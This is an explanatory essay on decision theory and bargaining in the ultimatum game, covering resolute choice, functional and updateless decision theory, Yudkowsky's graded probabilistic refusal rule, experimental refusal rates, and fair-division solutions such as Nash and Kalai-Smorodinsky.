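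Letting bad luck cancel a commitment can also leave an agent worse off, as one of Gauthier's examples shows. A farmer considers promising to return a neighbour's help. The exchange has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20% chance of being worth 0, an average of 6.4, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The neighbour gets 9 if she doesn't help, 10 if she helps and he repays her, and 0 if she helps and he doesn't. A promise that lapses when he is unlucky is worth only 8 to her on average, so she turns it down. Only an unconditional promise would persuade her, and under Gauthier's revised view a rational farmer can't sincerely make one for a single exchange. An updateless farmer can, because he keeps the promise even when it turns out badly.

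Gauthier also argued that a person who thinks retaliation would be irrational may be unable to intend it. If so, a responder might need to believe that refusing is rational to become someone who refuses low offers. Parfit replied that this would make the belief useful without making it true. He imagined a demon who rewards people for believing that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally. The reward would give people a reason to acquire the belief, but no evidence for it.

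### Resolute choice and imagined contracts

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice is close to Gauthier's. A resolute person adopts the plan that is best as a whole and sticks to it, even where she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. McClennen (1993) argues in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that people who follow the standard theory have to settle for a second-best outcome because they can't treat rules as real constraints.

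One justification for resolute choice is that the earlier and later selves can both do better by cooperating. That works for the farmer, who is better off even after he has repaid his neighbour. It doesn't work for a responder in a single game who has been offered $1. Her earlier self gained a better chance of a $5 offer, but her later self loses $1 by refusing and gains nothing.

Meacham's proposal avoids this gap. His rule is to act as one would have bound oneself to act, had the option been available. A responder who would have signed a contract to refuse anything below $5 therefore refuses the $1, even if the policy has brought her nothing so far. This is very close to updateless decision theory and faces the same objection, that it is unclear why she should honour a contract she never signed.

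### The functional decision theory reply

Parfit regards the disposition as useful and the costly act as an unwelcome side effect. The philosopher David Lewis took a similar view of nuclear deterrence. He held that it could be rational to intend retaliation but irrational to carry it out.

Proponents of functional decision theory deny that being disposed to refuse can be rational while actually refusing is irrational, if the proposer predicts the decision itself. An accurate prediction matches whatever the responder's decision procedure leads her to do, so she can accept after he has predicted a refusal only if he made a mistake.

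This reply handles Schelling's Case well. The robber only needs to know that the man won't open the safe, and the robber's actions don't depend on whether the man will burn his manuscripts. An FDT agent therefore has no reason to call the burning rational.

The coconut case is harder because the threat came from a lapse of memory. An FDT agent would say that ignoring threats was still the best policy, since it prevented many threats and lapses were rare. But the man on the island already knows that this threat came from one of those lapses. Similarly, a responder with a policy of refusing gets a $1 offer only if the proposer has misread her or was never paying attention.

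### The Bomb

In William MacAskill's Bomb case, the mistake is extremely rare and sticking to the policy is extremely harmful to the agent. In one version, she is alone at the end of the universe and has to take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb, which would leave her with hours of cleaning. The left-hand box is either empty or holds a real bomb that would burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the real bomb there only if he expected her to take the right-hand box, and he errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She sees the bomb in the left-hand box.

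An FDT agent takes the left-hand box and dies. Before the prediction, a policy of going left carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, because almost everyone who adopted it would find the box empty. Going right guaranteed hours of cleaning. Going left is therefore the better policy unless death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning.

Critics think this refutes the theory. The agent can see the bomb, so she doesn't need to estimate the risk of one. Nobody will ever predict her again, so her death can't protect her from future harm.

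The case has the same structure as a single ultimatum game with a proposer who is right 90% of the time.

| | $10 game | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy beforehand | Refuse $1 | Take the left-hand box |
| What an accurate predictor would have done | Offered $5 | Left the box empty |
| What the agent sees | A $1 offer | A bomb |
| How often someone with this policy sees it | One time in ten | Once in a trillion trillion |
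| Cost of keeping to the policy | $1 | Her life |

Refusing seems more reasonable when it costs only $1, but the argument is the same. If the visible bomb is a decisive reason to go right, a visible $1 offer seems to be a decisive reason to take the dollar. Someone who wants to refuse the dollar and avoid the bomb needs a principle that distinguishes the two cases.

Gauthier holds that a rational person can't sincerely make what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would lose her more, if she carried it out, than she had gained from her policy. This limit would keep her away from the bomb but allow her to refuse $1 in a long series of games. It would not justify refusing in a single game, which is the case that updateless decision theorists most want to defend.

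### Treating the theories as advice about commitment

A recent proposal tries to resolve the deadlock by treating functional decision theory (FDT) as a theory of commitment instead of a theory of rational choice. A person would make one very general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. From then on she would act much like an FDT agent. She would refuse the $1 and take the left-hand box because of her earlier commitment, without having to claim that either choice was rational when she made it or that it affected the past. Whether a real person could keep that commitment when faced with a bomb is a psychological question.

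The proposal makes the behaviour easier to understand, but its supporters have to concede Parfit's main point, because it justifies becoming a refuser without settling whether refusing is rational. It also gives less guidance to someone who never made the commitment and now sees a $1 offer. A causal decision theorist would apply the commitment only to predictions that it could still influence. Supporters reply that this exception hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has yet predicted them accurately enough to tell the difference.

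### Causal decision theorists who commit in advance

If the benefit comes mostly from commitment, a CDT agent may not need the newer theories. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that CDT agents can cooperate by using conditional programs. A classic example for the prisoner's dilemma, the game the psychological twins played, is a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each program reads the other's code, which is an ordinary causal process.

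A CDT responder could use the same method in the $10 game. Before the proposer decides, she publishes a program that will answer for her and refuse anything below $5. If he reads it and wants money, he offers $5. She does as well as an updateless responder, and she never has to decide whether to refuse a $1 offer, because the program does it for her. (DiGiovanni doubts that such commitments prevent clashes when both sides make them, which is a separate problem.)

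A commenter on DiGiovanni's post objected that CDT agents who keep committing themselves in this way have in effect adopted logical decision theory. DiGiovanni replied that these agents would commit only when doing so influences what others expect of them. They would still keep their $100 in a counterfactual mugging they had no chance to prepare for, and they would have no reason to act on a commitment they merely wish they had made.

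Some defenders of standard decision theory say that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham attributes this position to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. On this view, a CDT responder who gets $1 offers is reasoning soundly, and she gets them because she lacks a contract that binds her to refuse.

Meacham rejects that principle and also shows that it wouldn't fully protect CDT. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem filled the boxes before the agent was born. Binding herself to take one box can't affect their contents, so a CDT agent takes both boxes even if she can bind herself. An EDT agent would bind herself to take one, because doing so is evidence of a favorable prediction.

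The equivalent in the $10 game is a proposer who studied the responder before she could commit. If he predicts her response accurately enough that refusing is the better policy, the theories differ as follows.

| Responder's first chance to bind herself | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposer makes his forecast | Binds herself to refuse $1 | Binds herself to refuse $1 | Refuses $1 with or without binding |
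| After the forecast, before she sees the offer | Stays free and accepts $1 | Binds herself to refuse $1 | Refuses $1 with or without binding |
| Never | Accepts $1 | Accepts $1 | Refuses $1 |

The choice of decision theory makes little difference to the offers responders get if they can commit openly and early. It matters when a responder had no chance to commit but the proposer can still predict what they would do. An updateless responder then gets better offers than a CDT or EDT responder.

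That advantage depends on proposers being able to tell that she would refuse. DiGiovanni points out that deciding based on what one knows works well in most situations, so others may not believe that an agent will stop doing so when the stakes are high. A proposer can check a signed contract or a published program, but a responder who has neither must hope he correctly predicts that she would turn down a dollar she could have by accepting.

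## How often to refuse

The two policies considered so far are accepting every offer and refusing anything below $5. Accepting every offer encourages offers of $1, while refusing anything below $5 wastes the whole $10 whenever a lower offer is made anyway. Yudkowsky points out that under the second policy, both players would get nothing even if the proposer thought $4.99 was fair and the responder thought $5 was.

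An alternative is for the responder to refuse low offers only some of the time. She has to refuse often enough that a low offer earns the proposer less on average than a fair one. Refusing more often than that costs both players money without improving the proposer's incentives.

An earlier version of the idea, in Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), involves no randomness. Two players who can read each other's code play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They earn 12 points each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect. One player proposes to defect in one round while the other cooperates in all four, which would give him 14 points and her 9. She would get one point more than from mutual defection, but if she agreed, everyone who read her code would propose the same. Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse,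 but that she could safely accept a bargain worth 10 to her and 11 to him. He would then get less than the 12 points the fair bargain would have given him, so he gains nothing by insisting on a division that favours him.

In the $10 game the two shares add up to $10, so if the responder accepts an unfair offer, the proposer gets more than $5. She can reduce his gain only by refusing. If she refuses at random, with a probability she chooses, she can lower his average gain by exactly as much as she needs to.

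### The graded-refusal formula

Take $5 as the fair share for now. If the responder accepts an offer of *q* dollars with probability *p*, the proposer expects *p*(10 − *q*) dollars. To make this less than the $5 he would keep from a fair offer, she needs

*p* < 5 / (10 − *q*)

Under graded refusal, she always accepts $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer with a probability just under this limit. An offer of $4 would leave the proposer $6, so she accepts it slightly less than five times in six. The table gives the limits, so her actual acceptance probabilities for offers below $5 are slightly lower.

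| Offer | Chance she accepts | Proposer's expected gain | Responder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5/9 (56%) | $5.00 | $0.56 |
| $2 | 5/8 (63%) | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $3 | 5/7 (71%) | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $4 | 5/6 (83%) | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The responder still suffers far more from a low offer than the proposer does. Refusal is meant only to stop the proposer from profiting by it. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post about the rule, quotes a passage from one of Yudkowsky's novels in which children learn that a low offer could be an honest mistake, and that they shouldn't try to destroy everything the other player hoped to gain.

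The probability has to be slightly below the limit because a proposer who expects exactly $5 from every offer has no reason to prefer the fair one. A commenter on the 2013 post imagined "pirates", who choose whatever is worst for the other player when two options are equally good for themselves. A pirate would offer $1, so the responder would expect 56 cents instead of $5. Yudkowsky prevents this by raising the limit to a power slightly greater than one:

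*p* = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

For a $4 offer, this gives an acceptance probability of about 0.832. The proposer expects about $4.99 and the responder about $3.33. (Yudkowsky gives $4.98 and $3.32, apparently because he rounds the probability to 83% first.) For a $1 offer, the proposer expects $4.97. His average gain falls as his offer gets worse, but only by three cents in all.

A simpler rule is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered, *q*/10. The proposer then expects *q*(10 − *q*)/10 dollars, so $5 is still his best offer. But the responder turns down half of all $5 offers, which leaves each player with an average of $2.50. She could fix this by always accepting $5 or more, but she would still refuse 60% of $4 offers. Under graded refusal she refuses only 17% of them, which is enough to make offering $4 less profitable than offering $5.

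A harsher rule can be worse for the responder even when the proposer gives in to it. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why the responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered, which would push the proposer to offer more than half. If offers must be in whole dollars, his best offer is $7. She accepts it 49% of the time and averages $3.43, less than the $5 she would get from a fair offer that she always accepts.

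### What randomness adds and what it costs

Another commenter there correctly objected that graded refusal can't get a rational proposer to offer more than a fixed minimum of $5 would. But graded refusal wastes less when a low offer arrives for some other reason. If a proposer offers $4 because he sincerely believes it is fair, a fixed minimum leaves both players with nothing, while graded refusal produces a deal five times in six. If he offers $4.99, graded refusal produces a deal 99.8% of the time.

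The same commenter worried that an optimistic proposer might make a low offer and hope to be lucky. With a fixed minimum, any offer below it is certain to be refused. Under graded refusal, a $1 offer gives him a better than even chance of keeping $9, and an average penalty of three cents may not deter him.

Experiments give some reason to doubt that people respond to such small differences. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games*, had 425 students make offers to a computer for 200 rounds. The students knew the exact chance that the computer would accept each offer. The table scales the sums to a $10 game.

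| Offer | Chance the computer accepts | Proposer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 44% | $3.30 |
| $5.00 | 55% | $2.75 |
| $7.50 | 70% | $1.75 |
| $10.00 | 100% | $0 |

The lowest offer was the most profitable, and generosity was pointless because a computer has no use for money. Yet the average offer was $3.72, and it was still about $3.60 in the last 50 rounds. Strongly risk-averse students offered more, as did those who failed a simple probability test. An average difference of 55 cents didn't bring everyone to the best offer, so a difference of one to three cents probably wouldn't either.

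The proposer's risk aversion can help the responder, though. A $4 offer gives the proposer a five-in-six chance of $6, while a fair offer gives him $5 for certain. Both average $5, but a proposer who dislikes risk will take the certain $5. Deterring a proposer who enjoys gambling would take a larger penalty than the formula provides.

The responder also has to refuse when the roll requires it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told their boss before a yearly performance review how likely they were to stay at the company after each possible rating: 100% for the highest, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if they were put on an improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll. The employee had offered to generate the random number in a way the boss could check, but the boss didn't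 think it necessary.

If the die roll had meant leaving, the employee might have been tempted to ignore it and keep a job they wanted. A responder who sees a $1 offer faces the same kind of temptation, and rolling a die only postpones it until after the roll. A proposer who suspects that she will quietly reroll until the result lets her accept has no reason to offer $5.

### A version of Chicken

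The same method works in other games if refusing leaves both players worse off and the responder knows what the other player stands to gain. Let *D* be what he gets if she gives in to his demand, *F* what he would get from a fair arrangement and *N* what he gets if there is no deal. If she gives in with probability *p*, he expects *pD* + (1 − *p*)*N*. This is less than *F* when

*p* < (*F* − *N*) / (*D* − *N*)

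In the $10 game, *F* is 5, *N* is 0 and *D* is 10 − *q*, which gives the earlier formula.

In another version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5 points instead of 1, and each driver loses 100 in a crash instead of 1,000. A driver who swerves alone still loses 1. They could fairly toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 points to each on average. If one driver instead commits to going straight, the other can make that commitment worth less to him than the coin toss by swerving with a probability just under (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or about 97%.

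When she meets such a driver, she loses about 3.8 points on average, compared with 1 if she always swerved and 100 if she never did. A driver who knows her policy does slightly better by agreeing to the coin toss.

Even if she lost ten times as many points in a crash (1,000), her average loss would hardly change. She would swerve about 99.7% of the time, so crashes would be about a tenth as common. She would still lose an average of about 3 points to crashes each time somebody committed against her.

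She has to know his payoffs to calculate how often to swerve. Suppose winning is worth 20 points to him instead of 5. The coin toss is then worth 9.5 to him, but if she swerves 97% of the time, he averages more than 16 by going straight. To deter him, she would have to swerve no more than about 91% of the time. This problem doesn't arise in the ultimatum game, because his share is always whatever remains of the $10.

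### How well the proposer has to read her

A proposer who sometimes misreads the responder will make her some low offers whatever her policy. With graded refusal, she loses less from these mistakes because she still accepts most of these offers.

Suppose he reads her correctly with probability *r*. He offers $4 if he thinks she accepts everything and $5 if he thinks she doesn't. Accepting everything earns her an average of 4*r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − *r* dollars. Under graded refusal, she gets $5 when he reads her correctly and an average of about $3.33 when he misreads her, for an overall average of 5*r* + (10/3)(1 − *r*) dollars. Graded refusal therefore earns her more than accepting everything when *r* is above 5/8. Always refusing $4 earns her more than accepting everything only when *r* is above 5/6.

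For a low offer of *l* dollars, graded refusal beats accepting everything when *r* is greater than 10/(20 − *l*).

| Low offer | Accuracy needed for total refusal | Accuracy needed for graded refusal |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 56% | 53% |
| $2 | 63% | 56% |
| $3 | 71% | 59% |
| $4 | 83% | 63% |

The difference is largest when the low offer is $4. At 90% accuracy, the responder then averages $4.10 by accepting everything, $4.50 by always refusing the low offer, and $4.83 by graded refusal.

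These figures assume that the proposer offers $5 to everyone he believes is a refuser. He has less reason to do that under graded refusal. Suppose he is 90% sure that she follows the formula, and thinks that otherwise she accepts everything. A $4 offer then earns him an average of 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $6 = $5.10, which is more than the $5 he would keep by offering $5, so he offers $4. If he were instead 90% sure that she always refused $4, the same offer would earn him an average of 60 cents.

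Graded refusal therefore works only if the proposer is almost certain that the responder is using it. A responder who expects some doubt has to refuse more often. In this example, she could accept $4 at most about 81% of the time, instead of 83%.

### When some responders accept everything

A proposer who can't tell responders apart at all has to go by how they behave on average, so responders who accept everything make low offers more attractive. Suppose a share *y* of responders accept everything and the rest accept $1 with probability *p*. A $1 offer earns the proposer an average of 9(*y* + (1 − *y*)*p*) dollars. This is no more than $5 when

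*p* ≤ (5/9 − *y*) / (1 − *y*)

If a fifth of responders accept everything, the others can accept a $1 offer at most 4/9 of the time to keep the overall acceptance rate from exceeding 5/9. For a $4 offer, the overall limit is 5/6, so the others can accept at most 19/24 of the time.

| Share who accept everything | Highest rate at which the others can accept $1 | Highest rate at which the others can accept $4 |
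|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 83% |
| 10% | 51% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% | 79% |
| 40% | 26% | 72% |
| 50% | 11% | 67% |
| 60% | Cannot deter | 58% |

If more than 5/9 of responders accept every offer, the others can't deter $1 offers even by always refusing them, because a proposer who offers $1 still averages more than the $5 from an even split.

Far fewer accepters can undermine a policy that leaves only a small margin. In an example from Yudkowsky, most responders accept $3 offers 70% of the time, so offering them $3 earns the proposer $4.90 on average. But some responders are "doves", who accept $3 offers 90% of the time, which raises the average to $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering $3 earns the proposer more on average than a fair offer. If the doves accepted every $3 offer, the threshold would be one in 21. With the exponent of 1.01, which leaves a margin of less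 than two cents at $3, the threshold for unconditional accepters would be about one in 120.

A comment under the 2013 post had already made a similar point. The proposer's expected gain has to fall steeply enough that a few exploitable players don't make it worthwhile for everyone else to ask for more than a fair share.

When responders are anonymous, this makes refusal a public good, a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it. If 200 of 1,000 responders accept everything and the other 800 accept $1 slightly less than 4/9 of the time, proposers do best to offer $5, and the 200 accepters receive it too. If one of the 800 starts accepting everything, the average value of a $1 offer to proposers rises by only half a cent. Unless they were already within half a cent of changing their minds, they go on offering $5. She also keeps the whole dollar from any stray $1 offer,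 instead of an average of 44 cents. Each of the 800 could reason the same way, and if they all did, everyone would be offered $1. The population in Nowak and colleagues' model turns selfish in a similar way when proposers know nothing about responders.

Logical decision theories suggest a partial answer. If the 800 all decide by the same procedure, each can treat her choice as settling what all of them do. They get $5 each if they all refuse $1 offers, but only $1 each if they all accept. If only 400 of the 1,000 share a procedure and the rest accept everything, however, a $1 offer is worth at least $5.40 to the proposer whatever the 400 do, so refusing it only loses them money. A responder's reason to refuse an anonymous offer therefore depends on how many others think as she does, which is hard for her to know.

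### How often people refuse

Yudkowsky compares graded refusal with acceptance rates that match those reported in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015) for 306 students at a Californian university. Each student responded to 20 offers, four at each whole-dollar value from $1 to $5, after hearing that the offers came from 20 earlier participants. The researchers paid a randomly chosen subset of the students according to their answers.

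De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues (*Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, 2011) ran a similar experiment with 403 psychology students in Belgium. Each student responded to ten offers to divide €10, five of them even splits.

| Offer | Graded refusal (upper limit) | Calvillo and Burgeno | De Neys and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 98% |
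| 4 | 83% | 79% | Not offered |
| 3 | 71% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 63% | 27% | 17% |
| 1 | 56% | 20% | 11% |

Like graded refusers, the students accepted nearly all fair offers and refused unfair ones more often the lower they were. At $4, the Californian refusal rate is close to the rate the formula gives. A proposer would have averaged $4.74 from offering $4 and $4.80 from offering $5, so the lower offer would have earned slightly less, as Yudkowsky's rule requires.

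The students refused offers below $4 much more often than they needed to. An offer of 3 would have earned the proposer an average of 3.15 in either country's currency, and an offer of 1 would have earned $1.80 in California and €0.99 in Belgium. Yudkowsky suggests that people may be following a more vengeful rule, under which the proposer gets about as much on average as he offered. They would then accept an offer of *q* with probability *q*/(10 − *q*), which is 43% for an offer of 3, 25% for 2 and 11% for 1. The rule fits the low offers fairly well, but it predicts a 67% acceptance rate for $4 offers, and the Californians accepted 79%.

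Yudkowsky also raises the possibility that strictness may make sense for responders who expect proposers to meet some doves, who accept any offer. If strict responders accept $3 only 45% of the time, doves could make up nearly half of the population before offering $3 earned the proposer an average of $5. But the students' behaviour doesn't show that they were strict for this reason.

The averages could also arise without anyone refusing at random. Akdeniz and van Veelen report that many people in experiments refuse every offer below some minimum and accept the rest. The Californian rates would result if 20% of students accepted anything from $1 up, 7% had a minimum of $2, 18% a minimum of $3, 34% a minimum of $4 and 17% a minimum of $5, and the remaining 4% refused even $5.

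The spread of individual answers supports this explanation. If every student had a 20% chance of accepting each $1 offer, the share of the four offers that each accepted would have had a standard deviation of about 0.20. If a fifth of students had accepted all four and the rest none, the standard deviation would have been about 0.40. Calvillo and Burgeno found 0.38, so most students must have given the same answer to all or nearly all of their $1 offers. For $3 offers, the two figures would have been 0.25 and 0.50. They found 0.42, which suggests that students varied their answers more at $3.

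If a proposer can't tell responders apart, a mixture of fixed minimums can deter him as well as graded refusal can, because his offer has the same chance of being refused either way. But if he can tell them apart, he offers $2 to a responder whose minimum is $2 and $5 to one who follows the formula.

Akdeniz and van Veelen give another reason to doubt that refusals are only mistakes. People who wanted only money but sometimes made mistakes would still accept any positive offer more than half the time, yet people refuse a range of low offers more often than they accept them. This also counts against graded refusal, at least in the simple form with no doves, because its formula never requires a responder to refuse more than half of any kind of offer.

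People who are good at resisting a tempting wrong answer tend to accept more low offers. Both teams measured this with the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Test scores correlated modestly with acceptance, at 0.14 in California and 0.27 in Belgium. By Yudkowsky's reading of a graph, the highest-scoring third of the Californians accepted 92% of $4 offers. A proposer who knew he was facing that group would have averaged $5.52 by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5, so the most reflective students were the ones who failed to deter a slightly unfair offer.

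Calvillo and Burgeno interpret refusal as a quick emotional reaction that more careful thinkers override. They cite studies in which people refused more low offers when drunk, short of sleep or under time pressure, and fewer after a ten-minute delay. They also cite contrary evidence from a brain-stimulation experiment, in which people accepted more unfair offers when researchers disrupted a region thought to restrain selfish impulses. Even if most refusals come from anger, they could deter low offers, since a proposer can anticipate an angry refusal as well as a calculated one.

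## What counts as too little

A responder can't use graded refusal until she has decided what her fair share is. So far that share has been $5. Economists have proposed several general methods for finding a fair division, and in the plain $10 game they all give $5. In slightly more complicated games the methods give different answers, so two reasonable players can disagree about whether an offer is too low.

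### Equal gains in money

The simplest method is to work out what each player would have without a deal, and then split equally whatever the deal adds. The buyer and seller of the used car, who value it at $8,000 and $5,000, would settle on $6,500 and gain $1,500 each. In the $10 game neither player gets anything without a deal, so each should get $5. If a third party had promised the responder $2 if there was no deal, a deal would add only $8. She would then be due $6, and the proposer $4.

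The Shapley value extends this idea to larger groups. If the players join a project one at a time and each takes whatever their arrival adds, a player's Shapley value is the average of what they take over all possible orders. In the $10 game, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each player averages $5.

The answer depends on who counts as a player. If the proposer has a business partner who must also agree to the deal, each of the three arrives last a third of the time, and the responder's value falls to $3.33. Similarly, suppose a factory makes $1 for each of its 10 workers but can't open without its owner. The owner's Shapley value is $5, and each worker's is 50 cents. If two people own the factory and both must agree to open it, the owners' combined value rises to $6.67, and each worker's falls to 33 cents.

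### Nash's solution

An equal split of money may not benefit both players equally, because a dollar can matter more to one than to the other. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) looked for a method that would work for anything people bargain over. He represented each person's preferences by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, that the person prefers.

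Different players' utilities have no common unit. Doubling all of a person's utilities, or adding 10 to each, would leave the preferences they describe and the person's choices unchanged. Two players therefore can't split utility evenly, since nothing determines how much of one player's utility equals one unit of the other's.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money but can barter. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Jack's smaller number doesn't mean he got a worse deal, because multiplying all of his utilities by 2.4 would make the gains equal without changing anything about him.

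Nash measured each player's gain in utility over the no-deal outcome and set conditions that a fair bargain should meet. No other bargain should be better for both players. If their positions are symmetric, they should gain equally. Removing bargains they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change their choice. The only method that meets all these conditions, whatever units the players use, is to choose the bargain with the largest product of gains. Bill and Jack's product is 12 × 5 = 60. Doubling Jack's utilities would double the product for every bargain, so the same one would still have the largest product.

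The method gives equal profits to two people who value money in proportion to its amount. In the $10 game, the product of the shares is 25 for an even split, 24 for $6 and $4, and 9 for $9 and $1.

### Where two solutions differ

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected Nash's condition about unavailable bargains because they thought a player who gives up very good options should get something in return. They replaced it with a monotonicity requirement, described in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), under which better options can't leave a player worse off. Their solution gives each player the same fraction of the most he or she could have gained.

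Suppose a tax takes everything the responder receives above $5, and offers can be in cents.

| | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| Most that each could keep | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Nash solution | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | $6.67 | $3.33 |

On Nash's view the tax is irrelevant, because it affects only offers above $5, which the players wouldn't have chosen anyway. Kalai and Smorodinsky would reply that an even split gives the responder everything she could hope for and the proposer only half. Their solution gives each player two-thirds of their best result.

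*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a case with three defensible answers. Two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays them 4 and 1, which is the larger total. The other pays 2 each, which is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between the options pays 3 and 1.5 on average, which gives the largest product of payoffs. If the options paid 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, every impartial standard would recommend the coin toss. This kind of disagreement therefore requires some asymmetry between the players, which most real bargains have.

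Reasoners who want to agree might settle on whichever standard is best known. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) makes a case for relying on the economic literature, because other reasoners are more likely to find solutions that economists have already found. But that still leaves at least the two solutions in the table. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, instead asked which norm a society could most easily sustain if its members could break it at a cost. Depending on the assumptions, the answer was the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money or something else.

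### An honest disagreement

Now suppose that the proposer sincerely thinks he should keep $6, while the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. He offers her $4.

| Her policy for $4 offers | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | $6.00 | $4.00 | None |
| Graded refusal | About $5.00 | About $3.33 | About $1.67 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $10.00 |

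Always accepting wastes no money, but it rewards any proposer who says he believes in a $6 share, whether or not he does. With graded refusal, she doesn't have to judge his sincerity, because an honest proposer and a pretender both expect slightly less than $5. He can also see that she hasn't profited from her standard at his expense, because she expects only $3.33, which is less than the $4 he thinks she is due.

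Their average loss grows with the size of the disagreement. It would be 91 cents if he thought his fair share was $5.50, and $4.44 if he thought it was $9. In the game with the tax, a proposer who uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution offers $3.33 to a responder who uses the Nash solution. She accepts slightly less than 75% of the time, so they lose an average of $2.50 even though each applies a standard solution correctly.

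Stastny and colleagues found the same problem in learning programs. One kind of program learns to cooperate by maximising a chosen measure of joint welfare, and punishes its partner for departing from what that measure requires. Two such programs can fail to cooperate if their designers chose different measures, because each may treat the other's attempt to cooperate as a violation. Programs that could follow more than one measure cooperated significantly more often. But Stastny and colleagues also found that, even with this flexibility, a program is easier to exploit the more readily it cooperates with partners that use other measures.

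### Accepting less if the other side also gets less

Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal for the four-round prisoner's dilemma also works for honest disagreements. Its general rule is that a player should accept less than her fair share only if the other player also gets less than his. A player who thinks 12 points each is fair would judge possible bargains like this:

| Her points | His points | Her answer |
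|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | Accept, as the fair result |
| 11 | 13 | Refuse, because he gets more than 12 |
| 9 | 14 | Refuse, because he gets more than 12 |
| 10 | 11 | Accept, because he also gets less than 12 |
| 8 | 8 | The result if they don't agree |

Suppose he honestly believes that 11 for her and 13 for him is fair. He will resent her demand for 12 just as she resents his for 13. Both can still accept 10 for her and 11 for him. He has gained nothing from his standard, and he can see that she gets less than the 11 he would have given her. They waste some points, but each gets more than the 8 they would get without an agreement.

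*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* explains that, in practice, each player would draw up a list of acceptable bargains. One player's list might start at 100 points each, then give her 98 and the other player 99, then 96 and 98. Each step leaves both players worse off, but she loses more. If the bargains become too lopsided, the list should end well before the no-deal outcome. The two lists should meet somewhere unless one player has a very distorted idea of fairness.

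She also has to consider what else he could do. Buying half as many paperclips from him in response to an unfair price doesn't leave him worse off if he can sell the other half to someone else on the same terms.

The proposal doesn't specify which result is fair. Yudkowsky accepts that utilities have no canonical even split, and assumes that some method supplies a fair result to start from. He hoped that knowing how players should use the fair result would provide clues about what it is.

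### Letting each player set the other's payoff

In a reply to the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in which each player gets what the other considers fair for them. She thinks he deserves 12 and he thinks she deserves 11, so he gets 12 instead of 11 and she gets 11 instead of 10.

In the disagreement over $10, Armstrong's rule would give her the $4 he thinks she deserves and him the $5 she thinks he deserves, and the players would throw away the remaining $1. Graded refusal also leaves him with about $5 on average, but she averages only $3.33 because she sometimes has to give up her own $4 to keep him from getting $6. Random refusal is a cruder substitute for destroying only the disputed dollar, which the ultimatum game doesn't allow.

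Under Armstrong's rule, neither player can raise their own payoff by changing their idea of fairness, which also means that neither has any reason to be generous. If the proposer declared that the responder deserved $1 instead of $4, he would still get his $5. A "pirate", who hurts others whenever doing so doesn't lower his own payoff, would declare $1. He could also threaten to lower her share unless she raised his, and Armstrong acknowledged that the rule leaves room for blackmail.

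A small penalty would deal with the pirate. If she reduced the proposer's payoff by one cent for every dollar he took off her share, he would get $4.99 by allowing her $4 and $4.96 by allowing her $1. One commenter pointed out that Armstrong's rule is Yudkowsky's with the penalty set to zero. Another argued that well-informed players would choose penalties close to zero, and that larger ones make sense when players trust each other less or communicate badly.

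### Withholding and destroying

A responder who refuses $1 withholds her agreement to a deal, which leaves the proposer with what he would have had if they had never met. It would be different if she threatened to break his $20 window unless he offered her $9, because breaking the window would destroy something he had without a deal.

In his 1950 paper, Nash excluded threats like this by assuming that neither person can affect the other without consent. Under Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal, such threats can arise, but players should not give in to them. If bargaining fails, a player should do worse than the usual no-deal outcome only if the other player does too, which rules out paying a blackmailer who would profit from it.

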